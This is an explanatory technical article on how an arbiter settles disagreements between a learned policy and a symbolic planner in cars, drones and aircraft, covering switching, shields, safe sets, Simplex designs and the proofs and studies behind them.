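# Arbitration between a learned policy and a symbolic planner

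## When a learned policy and a planner propose different actions

Engineers often put two controllers in one robot, aircraft or car. One is a *learned policy*, usually a neural network, trained to map situations to actions. The other is a *symbolic planner*, which uses search, logic or optimisation to derive actions from explicit rules and an explicit model of the world. When the two propose different actions, a component or rule called the *arbiter* determines what the machine does.

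For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a delivery van is stopped in its lane 40 m ahead. The learned policy proposes to swerve 2 m to the side and pass the van without slowing down. The planner proposes to brake at 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 25 m. Either action might be fine, but swerving is a bad idea if a cyclist is coming the other way, and braking hard may be a bad idea if a lorry is close behind. The arbiter has a fraction of a second to choose, and it must choose again a tenth of a second later, when the van is 2 m nearer.

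A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the car's position and speed and the van's position. An *action* is what a controller can command in that state, such as a steering angle and a braking force. A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Some learned policies imitate recorded human driving. Others come from *reinforcement learning*, which Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe as a loop in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses an action, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the *reward*, and over many episodes the agent learns a policy with a large expected reward. The agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

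That sum does not rule out a crash. Designers can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that even a fully trained agent may still choose one. A symbolic planner has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *SAH-Drive* (2025) gives the Intelligent Driver Model as a typical example. This formula computes a car's acceleration along its path from its own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and some preset parameters. It is easy to work out why such a planner braked, but the formula does not cover driving round a van.

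### Three jobs for the symbolic part

The symbolic part can propose its own action, judge the action that the learned policy proposes, or serve as the *fallback controller*, the trusted controller that takes over when the arbiter overrules the learned policy.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that combines FlowDrive, a learned planner with some post-processing added, and PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that extends the Intelligent Driver Model. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate trajectories (five target speeds, each at three sideways offsets from the lane centre), scores them and proposes the best. A separate verifier assumes that all other road users will keep a constant velocity, and rejects any proposal, from either planner, that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring rule then selects from the remaining proposals.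 If none remain, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², an emergency stop that does not have to pass any check.

Le Large and colleagues ran the system on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from recorded traffic. The verifier rejected FlowDrive's proposal in 0.37% of time steps, PDM-Closed's in 0.45%, and both in 0.12% (197 of 166,806). The scoring rule ranked PDM-Closed higher in 28.8% of steps and FlowDrive higher in 18.6%. In the rest, the two tied and the system used the proposal from FlowDrive, the learned planner, by default.

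The car was at fault in 40 collisions with the verifier switched off and 16 with it on. But the two planners, each run alone under the same verifier, had 15 and 17, so using both prevented no further collisions. Using both did improve the overall driving score, which also counts progress and comfort. The combined system scored 94.18 out of 100, against 93.37 for the learned planner alone and 92.37 for the rule-based one. The collision counts are small, and the team's own inspection found that ten of the 16 remaining collisions were artefacts of the benchmark that no planner could have avoided. Still, the system's safety came from the verifier and the emergency brake rather than from adding a rule-based planner.

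In many driving systems, the symbolic part only checks the learned part's output. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reviews end-to-end driving systems, which learn to go from sensor data to a planned path. It reports that the component that decides the trajectory in these systems is either learned or only checks a learned one. Two of them, SafetyNet and InterFuser, use handwritten rules to check or constrain the network's output. A pure checker can reject the swerve but has no plan to replace it, so something else must supply the action.

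Some commercial systems include a complete second driving system. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as a dual stack, which pairs an end-to-end learned system with a safety-certified perception and planning system. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the software.

Some hybrids of networks and rules involve no arbitration. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza et al., 2023), a survey of such hybrids, describes a class in which the symbolic system supplies knowledge and the network makes the final decision. If the network can override the planner's advice, the planner only assists and cannot stop a bad action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) distinguishes capability from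 authority, so the learned controller may be the more capable of the two while its authority over the physical system stays conditional.

### Why "not crashed yet" is too weak

A judge needs a standard. The obvious one is to reject any action that causes a crash, and it is much too weak.

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wide wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 25 m at 8 m/s². No controller can now prevent the crash, and the car will hit the wall at about 15 m/s even if it brakes immediately. An arbiter could have prevented the crash by intervening 15 m earlier, when the car still met the "no crash" standard.

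Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish two sets of states. (*Runtime assurance* is the engineering practice of monitoring an unverified controller in operation and overriding it when needed.) The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment. The *safe set* is a smaller set of acceptable states in which the system always has some action that keeps it inside the set. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, the largest safe set is the states with v² ≤ 2ad, so at 10 m the car may do at most about 12.6 m/s. States that satisfy the constraints but lie outside this largest safe set are inevitable collision states, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as states from which every path the vehicle can physically follow eventually reaches a forbidden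 state. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats them as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, since an action that violates nothing now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

A *safe action* is one that is certain to keep the system in the safe set. If the system starts in the set and takes a safe action, its next state is also in the set, so another safe action is available there, and so on for as long as the system runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) bases its whole family of methods on this induction.

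The ideal arbiter would be what Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call a *perfect filter*. This is a function φ that takes a state *s* and a proposed action *a*, where φ(s, a) is always a safe action and φ(s, a) = a whenever *a* is already safe. A perfect filter is hard to build because a practical arbiter can approve only actions it can verify as safe. Krasowski and colleagues allow the check to reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

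How often an arbiter wrongly rejects an action depends a good deal on its fallback. In the van example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so braking no longer suffices once the car is 22 m from the van. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes roughly 0.9 seconds, in which the car covers 18 m, so a swerve still works if the next lane is free (ignoring the time the steering needs to respond). An arbiter whose only fallback is braking has to step in at 25 m and will block that swerve. At 10 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving, just over 6 m compared with 9 m. As Hobbs and colleagues put it, the existence, size and shape of a safe set all depend on the controller.

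Whether a state is safe also depends on what other road users might do. If they could do anything at all, hardly any state on a public road would be safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that practitioners often settle for "legal" safety, which does not count a collision against the system if someone else made it inevitable. The words "at fault" in the *Mosaic* verifier reflect this weaker standard.

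### Five ways to settle the disagreement

*Switching* hands full control from one controller to another. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a simple version that passes on the proposed command if the predicted next state lies in the safe set and otherwise sends the backup controller's command. In many designs, including versions of the Simplex architecture, the backup controller then keeps control until some release condition holds, so the car in front of the van would keep braking until then.

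A *veto* applies to a single action. The arbiter rejects the learned policy's proposed action, such as a swerve, and carries out another, which may be chosen at random from verified actions or produced by a failsafe controller. The learned policy proposes again at the next step. An arbiter computed from a model and a formal specification is usually called a *shield*, and Könighofer and colleagues call the kind that vetoes actions a post-shield.

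In *intersection*, also called pre-shielding or action masking, the arbiter first finds the actions that every component permits, and the policy then chooses among them. If the policy is a network that assigns probabilities to a small number of actions, the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. If no action is permitted by every component, the policy has nothing to choose from. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical course is then to lower the safety requirement, if possible.

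*Projection* replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so a swerve slightly too sharp for the road becomes slightly gentler. The arbiter finds this action by solving a constrained optimisation problem at each step. This requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when there are only a few discrete options. For example, it is hard to say whether braking is closer to swerving left or to swerving right.

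*Weighting* averages the proposals, or chooses between them, according to a measure of confidence in each. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues, 2024) defines the averaged action as (1 − λ) times the hand-built controller's action plus λ times the learned one, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, the car would make half the swerve with half the braking, which neither component proposed. Most earlier work kept λ fixed, but this method raises it when several networks trained to estimate future reward agree. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), each controller outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the method combines the two so that the hand-built controller dominates wherever the learned policy is uncertain.

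| Scheme | What the arbiter needs to know | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | The states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe, and when to hand control back | The commands of whichever controller is in charge |
| Veto | Whether one proposed action is safe in the present state, and a replacement that is | The proposed action, or the replacement |
| Intersection | The full set of actions that each component permits in the present state | A list of actions from which the policy chooses |
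| Projection | The safe actions, as constraints that a solver can handle, and a distance between actions | The safe action nearest to the proposed one |
| Weighting | How far to trust each component | An average of the proposals, or the more trusted one |

Unlike the other rows, the last row does not include the safe set. A weighting rule measures only confidence in a policy, which is different from the safety of an action.

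The other four schemes differ in practice mostly in what has to be computed and when. A veto requires checking one action, while intersection requires checking all of them. Krasowski and colleagues observe that when there is too little time to build the full set of verified actions, a failsafe replacement is the only feasible option. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes the current trade-off between correcting actions and switching. Correction filters must solve optimisation problems while the machine is running, and they introduce chattering, a rapid flicker between commands. Simplex avoids this, but it can leave the learned controller in charge only within the region that engineers have certified for the fallback. Real systems also mix the schemes. The *Mosaic* car vetoes unsafe trajectories, selects among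 the rest by score, and switches to the emergency brake if none remain.

### Guarantees, learning and the evidence for each

Anyone choosing among these schemes needs to know which of them give a guarantee, on what assumptions, and what a policy learns when it trains under an arbiter. The first difficulty in training is deciding which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the policy proposes the swerve, the arbiter makes the car brake instead, and a reward arrives. A training program can credit the reward to the swerve, credit it to the braking, or credit it to the swerve and subtract a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues find all three methods in the literature, and the policy learns something different about swerving from each.

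A policy shielded from the consequences of its bad proposals may keep making them. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which a policy with no information about its filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides. This could lead to *dependence*, where the policy behaves safely or well only while the arbiter is switched on, or to *exploitation*, where it earns reward through the arbiter's errors or interventions in ways the designer did not intend.

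The evidence on both questions comes in four kinds, which are not interchangeable. A proof covers every situation in its model, including those nobody thought to test, but nothing outside it. A shield can ensure that the system never reaches a state marked "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues say, but it cannot ensure that the vision system classified the object correctly. A proof that the car can stop within 25 m assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². If ice reduces this to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m.

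Controlled experiments can isolate causes. Switching off the *Mosaic* verifier while keeping both planners showed how many collisions the verifier prevented. Experiments are much weaker on rare events. Hobbs and colleagues report that in commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

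Service records show how arbiters perform with real sensors, weather and people. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system, which is an arbiter with a human in place of the learned policy, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a real aircraft, but it doesn't show how often the system misses a needed intervention or makes a needless one. Service records also seldom include a comparison group that flew or drove without the arbiter.

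Accident investigations give the most detailed account of a single case. Investigators can reconstruct which component proposed which action and whether and when an override occurred, and they sometimes find a hazard that no one had included in the model. But investigations happen only after something has gone wrong, so designers cannot use even a large number of them to estimate how often that type of arbiter fails.

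## Proofs for switching to a fallback controller

The standard design for switching grew out of the need to replace factory control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The improvement needed only a small change to the control program, but the last attempt to modify that program had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars. Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one.

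Their answer was the *Simplex architecture*. It lets the old and new controllers send different commands, as long as both keep the plant within the same safety limits, and a trusted controller takes over if the new one malfunctions. The team demonstrated it with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it was running and add any bugs they liked, and the bugs could not make the balancing worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process for making computer chips.

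### From sorting to steering

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha, who led this work, illustrates the principle with a sorting program. He supposes that engineers can prove a slow method (bubble sort) correct, but not a complicated fast one. They run the fast sorter inside a guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. Without the guard, a faulty sorter could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2, which is in order but wrong. A checker reads the output once to see whether it is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast sorter may take. If the output is late or out of order, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast sorter does, and bubble sort sets a lower limit on the speed.

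*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, argues for relying on one simple component rather than several good ones. In Sha's model, a program of complexity C, built with effort E, runs without failure for a given time with probability e^(−C/E), in suitable units. With C = 1 and E = 10, this is 0.90. Splitting the same effort among three teams whose programs vote lowers the probability of a correct result to 0.83, even if their bugs are independent, because each program works with probability only 0.74. Halving the complexity of the single program would raise its reliability to 0.95.

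A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether two degrees to the left is correct. Sha proposes an easier check, which is whether the trusted controller could still keep the system safe after the command. The arbiter rejects any command that might make this impossible and accepts the rest, even if it can't tell whether they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

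### Recoverable states and the proof

In current versions, the untrusted part is often a learned policy, and the other two parts are the fallback controller and the arbiter. Zheng and colleagues point out that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the policy. If stopping is always safe, a fallback that can only stop the car is enough.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback could take over from it and keep the system within its constraints forever. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues set no time limit in this definition because it is generally unknown how long the fallback will need to overcome the system's momentum. The recoverable states form a safe set that is specific to that fallback.

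The arbiter checks the system once every *control period*. At each check, it works out which states the system could reach before the next check if the learned policy stays in control. The *forward switching condition* holds if any of those states breaks a constraint, or if the system could be in an unrecoverable state at the next check. When the condition holds, the fallback takes over.

Yang and colleagues prove by induction that this is safe. The system starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at some later check. If the switching condition is false, the policy keeps control, and nothing it can do before the next check will break a constraint or make the system unrecoverable. If the condition is true, the fallback takes over and, by the definition of a recoverable state, can keep the system within the constraints from then on. Every state along the fallback's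 path is also recoverable, because the fallback can continue from there. The system is therefore recoverable at the next check in both cases, and the same argument applies to every check after that.

The proof holds for any learned policy, even a random or adversarial one, provided that the policy acts only through its commands and those commands stay within the machine's physical limits.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, NASA) proves a general version of this argument in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof by formal rules. To apply the proof to a new aircraft, engineers must prove that the aircraft starts in a suitable state, that the untrusted controller cannot do irreparable damage between checks, and that the fallback preserves safety for as long as it runs.

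One of their examples is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. The untrusted controller may fly it anywhere in an inner circle. When the drone leaves that circle, the fallback turns it round and flies it towards the centre. The ring between the two circles must be wide enough for the distance the drone can fly between checks, plus the diameter of its turn. For a drone that flies at 30 m/s, with one check a second and a turning radius of 100 m, a ring 230 m wide is enough.

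### When a braking car has to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the arbiter checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. The fallback needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so the state is recoverable if the gap is at least 40 m. But the arbiter cannot wait until the gap has shrunk to 40 m, because the learned policy might spend the next 0.1 seconds accelerating. If it can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², then in the worst case:

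- the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 m before the next check;
- its speed rises to 20.3 m/s;
- the fallback then needs 20.3²/(2 × 5) ≈ 41.2 m to stop.

The fallback must therefore take over once the gap is below about 43.2 m. At 43.3 m the policy may keep control for one more period, after which the fallback could still stop the car with about 8 cm to spare.

In general, for speed *v*, control period *T*, maximum acceleration *a* and braking rate *b*, the fallback must take over when the gap is less than vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b). The threshold rises to 56.6 m with a check every half second and to 74.4 m with a check every second.

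These thresholds assume that the policy gives the worst command it can. In the design by Yang and colleagues, the arbiter receives the policy's actual command and can calculate the threshold from that instead. If the policy proposes to brake gently at 1 m/s², it can keep control until the gap is 41.6 m.

### Finding the recoverable states

A short formula gives the recoverable states for the braking car. Most machines are harder, and according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design a new switching rule for each one.

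The earliest method computes a region in advance. It relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a number calculated from the system's state that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If the number starts below a certain level, it stays below it, so the system never leaves the region of states under that level. For linear systems these regions can be ellipsoids, and engineers find the largest one that fits inside the constraints by solving linear matrix inequalities, for which good software exists. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), this method has produced Simplex designs as complicated as automated landing for an F-16. But for a nonlinear machine, engineers first have to approximate the motion with linear equations.

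Some engineers map the region by simulation instead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They ran the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths and kept a region of states from which the robot always settled back onto the path. When it started in that region, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. It can move 0.05 m in one control period, so they lowered the switching limit to 0.631 m.

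They then tested the arbiter on a square track in a more detailed simulator, using a deliberately undertrained policy. The policy alone strayed up to 2.753 m from the path. With the arbiter, the maximum was 0.936 m, which was within the 1 m limit but well above the predicted 0.681 m. They attribute the gap between the predicted and measured maximum to the track's sharp corners, which their million simulations had not covered. The induction depends on the region it starts from, and they derived that region from a sample of cases rather than a proof.

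A third option is to predict the reachable states while the machine is running. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the arbiter computes every position that an autonomous vehicle could reach within a short time. It switches to the fallback if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach. But a short prediction does not by itself show that a state is recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead passes a one-second check because it can cover only 21.5 m in that time at full acceleration, but it needs 40 m to stop.

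Longer predictions are also a problem. Yang and colleagues explain that the calculation includes some states the system could not reach, to avoid missing any that it could. This excess tends to grow with the length of the prediction, and the computation required tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

They therefore predict only one control period ahead and use a *barrier certificate* to prove long-run safety. This is a function B of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the fallback is in control. Under the fallback, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to increase.

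For the braking car, with speed *v* and gap *d*, the function B = v² − 10d works. It is positive if the car reaches the obstacle while still moving. When the car brakes at 5 m/s², v² and 10d both fall at a rate of 10v, so B stays constant. At 20 m/s, B ≤ 0 requires a gap of at least 40 m, as before.

Yang and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for such functions. Because the program can return wrong answers, they check each result with Z3, a solver that looks for any state in which the conditions fail. For a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11, they found that levels from about 0.04 to 10.97 were recoverable, and the computation took less than 1.4 seconds. For a car that has to stop at a sign 11.3 units away, they found a certificate only when they treated the sign as 1.3 units closer.

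These methods are cautious, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reduces these unnecessary takeovers by extending the region as the machine runs. When the policy proposes an action that would leave the known region, the fallback takes over, and the software tries to prove that the fallback could have handled the state the action would have led to. If the proof succeeds, the arbiter will allow that action next time. If it fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region and adds it to the fallback.

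### Black-Box Simplex

All of this depends on a fallback that someone has verified. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex simply assume one, although the guarantee is worthless without it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to do without. Their arbiter always keeps a stored backup plan that it has already checked. In each control period:

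1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the policy's command and then takes the system to safety.
3. The arbiter uses a model of the machine to check that the whole sequence is safe, even if the machine repeats the last command for ever.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the arbiter keeps the old one.
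5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the arbiter moves on to the next.

In the braking example, the policy proposes to accelerate at a gap of 43.3 m. The fallback's sequence is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a standstill and stay there. This sequence passes the check, so the car accelerates. At the next check the policy proposes to accelerate again, but no sequence that starts by accelerating can now stop the car in time. The arbiter rejects the proposal, and the car carries out the rest of the stored sequence, which is to brake.

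The safety proof is another induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so the system is always following a safe plan. This holds even if the policy and the fallback are both wrong. An arbiter that rejected everything would also be safe, so the team prove a second theorem, about *transparency*. The learned policy keeps control at every step if all its commands are recoverable, if the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and if the arbiter accepts every safe sequence.

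In one simulation study of the design, robots spaced around a circle had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. To make the controllers unreliable, the team cut short the optimisation that both use. With seven robots, the fallback at one point proposed paths that crossed, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the arbiter rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without coming within 1.724 units of each other.

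The check used here has a gap, though. It accepts a plan if the robots keep their distance during the sequence and the straight paths they follow afterwards never cross. Two robots passing each other on parallel lines one unit apart would meet the second condition but break the 1.7-unit rule. This is unlikely here because the fallback sends every robot outwards from the centre. But the theorem holds only if the arbiter never accepts an unsafe plan, so such an error would void the guarantee.

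The other study simulated groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft, and the arbiter enforced a separation of 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced wide detours (minimum separation 5,342 feet), while Black-Box Simplex allowed much straighter paths (minimum 1,600 feet). With 15 aircraft, the networks alone let two collide. With Black-Box Simplex, the closest pair were 1,500.5 feet apart, and the aircraft formed something like a roundabout that nobody had programmed. These results show that the method can handle a complicated system. But the study covered a handful of symmetrical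 scenarios with no wind or sensor noise, so it gives little indication of how often the method would intervene in real traffic.

### Giving control back

The *reverse switching condition* determines when control returns to the learned policy. It has little effect on safety. The fallback keeps the system in recoverable states, so the arbiter can return control at any check where the forward condition is false. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) therefore uses a rule of thumb for the return and a strict proof only for the takeover.

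Handing back control too early can make the system switch rapidly between controllers. Suppose the fallback takes over when the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 43.0 m. After 0.3 seconds of braking, the speed is 18.5 m/s, the gap is 37.2 m, and the forward condition is false by less than 2 cm. If the policy gets control back and accelerates, the fallback has to take over again 0.1 seconds later. The car is safe throughout, but the ride would be uncomfortable for its passengers.

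The usual remedy is to require a larger safety margin for the return than for the takeover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each robot in a group its own arbiter. An arbiter returns control only when the robot's safety margin is more than *m* times the most that margin could shrink in one period, so the fallback should not be needed again for at least *m* periods. Such a rule can delay the return considerably. If the braking car had to be safe against a full second of worst-case acceleration, the fallback would keep braking until the car was moving at less than 0.4 m/s.

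Another method is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses a minimum time to rule out a system that alternates between controllers forever and so never finishes its manoeuvre. A minimum time can also help keep the system stable, because two controllers that are each stable can become unstable together if the arbiter alternates between them too quickly.

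For the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues set the minimum at 12.45 seconds, the longest the fallback had needed to settle in their simulations. This hardly mattered on a gently curving track, where the fully trained policy needed little help and averaged 0.54 m/s with or without the arbiter. On the square track, the policy averaged 0.730 m/s alone but strayed 1.375 m from the path. With the arbiter, it stayed within the limit but lost nearly all of its speed advantage, averaging 0.492 m/s compared with 0.490 m/s for the fallback alone.

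In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this by letting the arbiter choose among several fallbacks to suit the situation. Another variant, Neural Simplex, retrains the learned policy so that it needs fewer takeovers.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The proofs assume accurate sensing, a limit on how wrong the model can be, enough computing time and a safe starting state. The braking car example shows what happens when each assumption fails.

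If the distance sensor reads 2 m too long, the arbiter sees a true gap of 41.3 m as 43.3 m and leaves the policy in control. After 0.1 seconds of full acceleration, the fallback needs 41.2 m to stop but has only 39.3 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 4.4 m/s. An arbiter can allow for errors of a known maximum size. In the Black-Box Simplex study with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues assumed an error of up to 0.1 in both position and velocity, and the arbiter took about 1.5 milliseconds to compute everywhere the robots might end up. This doesn't help if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception.

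Model errors have a similar effect. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The fallback takes over at 43.2 m, as designed, and the car crashes at 7.4 m/s. The engineers could assume 4 m/s² from the outset, but this would raise the threshold to 53.5 m on dry roads as well. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical failures can change how a machine moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they combine it with control methods that tolerate such faults. If the model leaves out a hazard, such as a lorry close behind, a fallback can do what the proof requires and still cause harm.

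If a check takes half a second instead of a tenth, the policy can act unchecked for five times as long. Starting from a gap of 43.3 m, the car could reach 21.5 m/s with 32.9 m left, and would then hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s despite full braking. Engineers can overlook the need to limit this time. When Slagel and colleagues tried to prove that one drone could safely follow another, they found they had to add a maximum time between checks. Sha also requires that the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted parts or stop them from running on time.

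Black-Box Simplex tolerates slow checks better because the machine follows the stored plan, but a slow arbiter can still leave the learned policy with little control. In the F-16 study, a laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating 15 aircraft one after another to check a 30-second plan would take about eight seconds, but the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. A real version would need faster code or more processors.

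The last assumption is the first step of the induction. If someone switches the system on at 20 m/s with an obstacle 35 m ahead, the fallback takes over immediately and the car still crashes at about 7 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues avoided this by starting their robots at rest and giving the aircraft an initial plan to fly in separate circles indefinitely. On a road, a van that pulls out and stops 35 m ahead can put the car in the same unrecoverable state mid-journey, even if the policy and the arbiter have both worked correctly. To keep the guarantee, the arbiter would have to limit the car to about 17.9 m/s wherever a van might do this.

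## Proofs for vetoing actions and intersecting permitted sets

A Simplex arbiter has to check whether its fallback could still keep the machine safe, but an arbiter that vetoes single actions, or gives the policy a list of permitted ones, has to determine which actions are safe in each state. *Shield synthesis* computes these actions in advance from a model of the machine's surroundings and a written rule. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed the method for programs that respond continually to inputs, such as a traffic-light controller. The shield receives the controller's output and corrects it if it would turn the lights green in both directions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the method to learned policies.

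### From a written rule to a shield

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The policy opens and closes the inlet valve to save heating energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

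Engineers write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic, G means "always", X "at the next step", F "eventually" and U "until". With steps of one second, the rules for the tank are:

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), so the level always stays between the limits;
- G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), so whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for the two steps after that;
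- the same rule with "open" and "close" exchanged.

A program combines these rules with the model of the tank into a game with 602 states. In each round, the controller picks a valve setting and the environment picks the flows. The controller wins if it never breaks a rule. A controller that can follow the rules under the worst possible flows can also follow them under any others, including the ordinary flows of a real household.

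The program finds the winning states by working backwards. It removes every state that breaks a rule, then every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until a round removes nothing. In whole litres, the removals for the tank go as follows:

1. The program removes all states with 0 or 100 litres.
2. It removes 1 litre with the valve closed and at least one more second to wait, because the last litre could drain before the valve may open. It also removes 98 and 99 litres with the valve open and at least one more second to wait.
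3. It removes 2 litres with the valve closed and two more seconds to wait, and 96 and 97 litres with the valve open and two more seconds to wait.
4. The next round removes nothing, so all the remaining states are winning.

The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is a winning state. It therefore blocks closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres and opening it when the level is above 93. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can reach 99 before the valve may close again, so opening it at 94 can make the tank overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues' program computed the shield in less than a second.

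The same solution yields both a pre-shield, which lists the allowed actions before the policy chooses, and a post-shield, which corrects the choice afterwards. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) therefore treats the two as the same synthesis problem. With a pre-shield, the policy selects the safe action it ranks highest, whereas the basic post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be a poor one. In their improved version, the policy submits a ranking of actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-shield also works with a finished policy that has no input for a list of allowed actions.

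### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. The first is *correctness*, which means that the machine never breaks the rule and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof uses the same induction as for Simplex, with winning states in place of recoverable ones.

*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment in the game could force a violation within a finite number of steps after that action. An environment that picks at random, at every step, from everything the model allows is consistent with all that has happened so far. Whatever the controller does, this environment has some chance of picking the moves that lead to the violation. So no shield could allow the action and still guarantee the rule.

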